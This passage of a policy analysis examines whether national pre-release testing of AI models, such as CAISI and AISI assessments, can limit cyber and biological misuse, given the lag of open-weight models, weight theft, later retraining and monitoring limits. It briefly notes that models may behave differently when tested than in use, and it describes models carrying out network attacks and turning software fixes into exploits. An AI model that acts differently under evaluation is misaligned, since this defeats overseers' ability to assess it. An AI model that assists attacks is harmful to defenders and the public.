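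The other assessment, of Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the closest thing so far to a foreign test of a model before its weights are released. Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. In the British institute's test, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The institutes could warn defenders what to expect, but they could not make Moonshot change its plans.

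Independent testing also corrects what developers report about themselves. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI put the gap at about eight months, using tests it had chosen before seeing the results, some of them unpublished. DeepSeek's figures overstated its model's capabilities, but a developer that wanted to avoid restrictions would have an incentive to understate them, so a rule that relied on foreign companies' own safety results would be weak.

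A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, calls American testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in early 2025 but did not publish the results. The record in 2026 is better, and publishing faster would take little effort, but the models would still be in circulation by the time a warning came out. Testing them before release would require an agreement under which China checked its own companies' models for help with weapons. China's existing security assessments deal mostly with content instead.

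### How much time a national test can buy

If foreign open-weight models eventually match any American model, blocking the American one only delays the spread of its abilities. Suppose a law keeps a model from the public for T days, and an equally capable open-weight model appears abroad L days after the blocked model would have come out. The delay that the law achieves is:

delay = the smaller of T and L

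If L is 90 days, a 30-day review delays the capability by 30 days and a permanent ban delays it by only 90.

The newest estimate puts the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 93 days behind closed models as of 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index of general ability and measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open-weight one. The 93 days include the 29 days since Kimi's weights were released on 4 November. At release, Kimi matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By this measure, a ban on Fable 5.1 would have delayed access to that level of ability by about two months.

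The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon published it on 1 December, 27 days after the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download. Blocking Ergo would therefore have kept little from attackers, unless it was much better than Kimi at something dangerous that the general index does not measure.

Other estimates differ, mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI averages the gap in general ability over several months, while Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* look only at hacking.

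| Source and date | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
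| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |

The table includes no measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology, where the lag matters most for mass casualties. SecureBio uses a general lag of about four months to argue that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are free. That argument holds only if the lag in biology is about the same, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

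The true lead may also be longer than the table shows because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A ban could lengthen the lead further, because other developers could not train on an unreleased model's answers.

Someone who downloads a model may not be able to run it. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, so at one byte each the weights need about 700 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. A terrorist group could rent them too, but it would have to pay a company that might ask questions. This obstacle also weakens with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A national test might therefore delay a group with money and technical staff by a few months, and someone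 working alone at home by up to a year.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. AISI estimated that one long run against a simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. The older closed models that performed about as well cost roughly $85 per run.

The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Fasano and colleagues reported that Anthropic's partners used their early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Writing five months after the model was announced, they said GLM-5.3 had brought similar abilities to everyone. Five months was long enough for a great deal of software repair, but it would help much less in biology, where preparing means stockpiling medicine and training laboratory staff.

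Testing a closed model can be useful even if downloadable models soon catch up. If examiners find that the closed model gives novices serious help with a weapon, governments can expect a downloadable model to do the same some months later, and could start strengthening defences that do not depend on any developer.

### Stolen weights

A thief could copy a model's weights months before release, while only the developer's staff are using it. Testing the model before release would not itself prevent this theft, although an early test could show the company which models it most needs to protect.

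Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025, but a victim might not notice a theft or might keep it quiet. The thieves most likely to succeed are states, which have little reason to give the weights to terrorists. Terrorists could still get them if the state guarded its copy badly, sold it or shared it with an armed group it sponsored. Criminals might also steal a model to sell it, and a disloyal employee could pass one directly to terrorists.

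Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set the goal of protecting model weights against terrorists and insiders. A law could require companies to meet that goal, and specialists could test their security by trying to break in. Like a ban on release, this would help only until open-weight models caught up with the protected ones, because a terrorist group would then not need to steal the weights.

### Models that improve after the test

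A test result can go out of date within months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. It built both on the same base model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute then found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI's July assessment was correct for GLM-5.2 but greatly understated what more training could get out of the same base model.

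Z.ai made this improvement itself and gave the result a new name, so a law that covered Z.ai could have required a new test. Smaller changes are harder to deal with, because a developer may update a hosted model every few weeks and testing each version in full would overwhelm an agency of CAISI's size. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report after a substantial modification, which leaves officials and companies to argue about what counts as substantial.

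No such duty would cover a stranger who retrains a downloaded model in private. Users can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights, by giving it better tools or more attempts. AISI thinks it probably understated the abilities of open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. A test of an open-weight model should therefore allow for improvements that skilled users could make over the following years, which testers can only estimate.

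Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them than they do in ordinary use.

### Models the law does not cover

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below the computing cut-off in the main American bills. Limits based on a company's size could leave similar gaps. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue had doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025. Under Anthropic's proposed size limits, an American company with that revenue could have published a model like GLM-5.3 without a test if it spent no more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

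Legislators could close this gap by requiring quick tests of any model that does well on public benchmarks, whatever the size of its developer. This would burden the small companies and university groups that the exemptions exist to protect. Officials could reduce that burden by running the tests themselves, as CAISI already does with Chinese models at no cost to their developers.

Tests of general-purpose chatbots would not show what specialised biology tools can do. Biologists use these tools to speed up their research. A model such as Evo 2 learns from DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text, so examiners could not assess it by asking it questions in English.

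Developers of biological foundation models try to prevent misuse by leaving data on dangerous organisms out of the training set. This method is appealing because it doesn't rely on the model refusing requests, so it can work even if the weights are public. But Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may survive the filtering and that people can recover it with common techniques. The researchers, from Princeton, SecureBio and three other organisations, built a set of tests called BioRiskEval to measure how much of this knowledge remains.

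This result weakens the case for relying on filtering alone, but it does not show that a terrorist could make a weapon with such a tool. A user would need enough training to recover the knowledge, understand it and apply it in a laboratory. The danger comes mainly from skilled people, and the tools would matter more for designing a new agent than for copying a known one. Regulators could require a separate test before a developer publishes the weights of a biology tool.

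### Barriers that remain if a test fails

An attacker with a dangerous model still faces physical obstacles, which Kempkey and colleagues expect to limit the severity of AI-assisted attacks. Five other barriers could also prevent an attack or limit its harm, but some of them work only against users of hosted models.

Anthropic gives Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted, so a terrorist would have to pose as one, recruit someone inside one or steal an account. Vetting is practical for a few hundred organisations but not for the millions of people who use an ordinary chatbot. The NCSC found that criminals buy illegally resold access to hosted models, which shows that some people get past the checks on more widely available services.

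Account monitoring involves checking customers' activity for signs of a plot. This is difficult mainly because plotters are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of a company's 100 million users are planning an attack. If a monitoring system caught nine of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other users, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people, and only about one in 1,100 flagged accounts would belong to a plotter. Staff would have to read many private conversations to find the plotters, and then decide when to call the police. British Columbia's planned lawsuit against OpenAI over the school shooting concerns that decision.

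Screening of DNA orders applies whichever AI model an attacker used. Many companies that make DNA for laboratories check who the customer is and whether the order resembles part of a dangerous organism. Because these checks happen when an attacker tries to obtain physical material, they are especially useful against people using downloaded models. Their protection depends on how many suppliers take part and how well they check. DNA screening has no effect on chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

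Policing applies to every kind of attack. A group that needs premises, equipment and money leaves traces, and Aum Shinrikyo shelved its work whenever the police came near. AI could weaken this barrier by letting one person do what used to take a team, because there would be no accomplices to reveal the plot, but the purchases and the laboratory would be as visible as before.

An attacker who downloads a model avoids the provider's customer checks and account monitoring. Suppose these two barriers and two others each independently stop half of all biological plots. About 6 in 100 plots would get past all four barriers (0.5^4), but 25 in 100 would get past the two that remain when the model is downloaded (0.5^2). The true figures could be higher because the real barriers are not independent: a careful plotter is more likely to get past all of them.

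Public health, the fifth barrier, limits the harm after an attack. In 2001, doctors gave antibiotics to thousands of people who might have inhaled anthrax from the letters. This worked because a treatment existed, anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, and the number of people at risk was manageable.

### The case for resilience, and its limits

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that society should put more effort into coping with attacks and less into controlling models. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform.

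The routes that bypass testing strengthen the case for investing in defences against the attacks themselves. Better hospital computer systems, faster detection of outbreaks and larger stocks of medicine help whether an attacker used a hosted model, a stolen one or none at all. They don't require China's agreement, and they also help against accidents and natural epidemics, so the money is not wasted if an attack never comes.

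Slow change in organisations can hurt defenders as well as attackers. A terrorist group may take years to learn to use a new tool, but a small utility may also take years to replace old equipment, and the attacker needs to find only one utility that still uses it.

In October 2026, a wave of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October" strained the resilience of computer security. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says this was when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to such emergencies were struggling to keep up. Lambert sees even this as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs, but expects the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time.

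Publishing a security fix can help attackers exploit the flaw before users are protected. Researchers at Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model needed only the fixes, which the developers had published in Firefox's open code, as they normally do. Software makers could reduce this risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

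The stronger objection is that some harms happen too fast for any response to stop them. In an outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week, about 100,000 people will have caught the disease after ten weeks (100 × 2^10 = 102,400). Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines to pass full trials about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was a record. A chemical attack in a crowded station can kill people before an ambulance arrives, though it does not keep spreading as an outbreak does.

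How much resilience can replace testing therefore depends on the kind of attack. Most cyberattacks do damage that people can repair, and defenders learn from each one, so resilience can replace much of the testing for them. Defenders don't have the same chance to recover and learn after the release of a contagious agent, so stopping the attempt matters far more. The most dependable ways to stop it, such as DNA screening and policing, work whichever AI model the attacker has.
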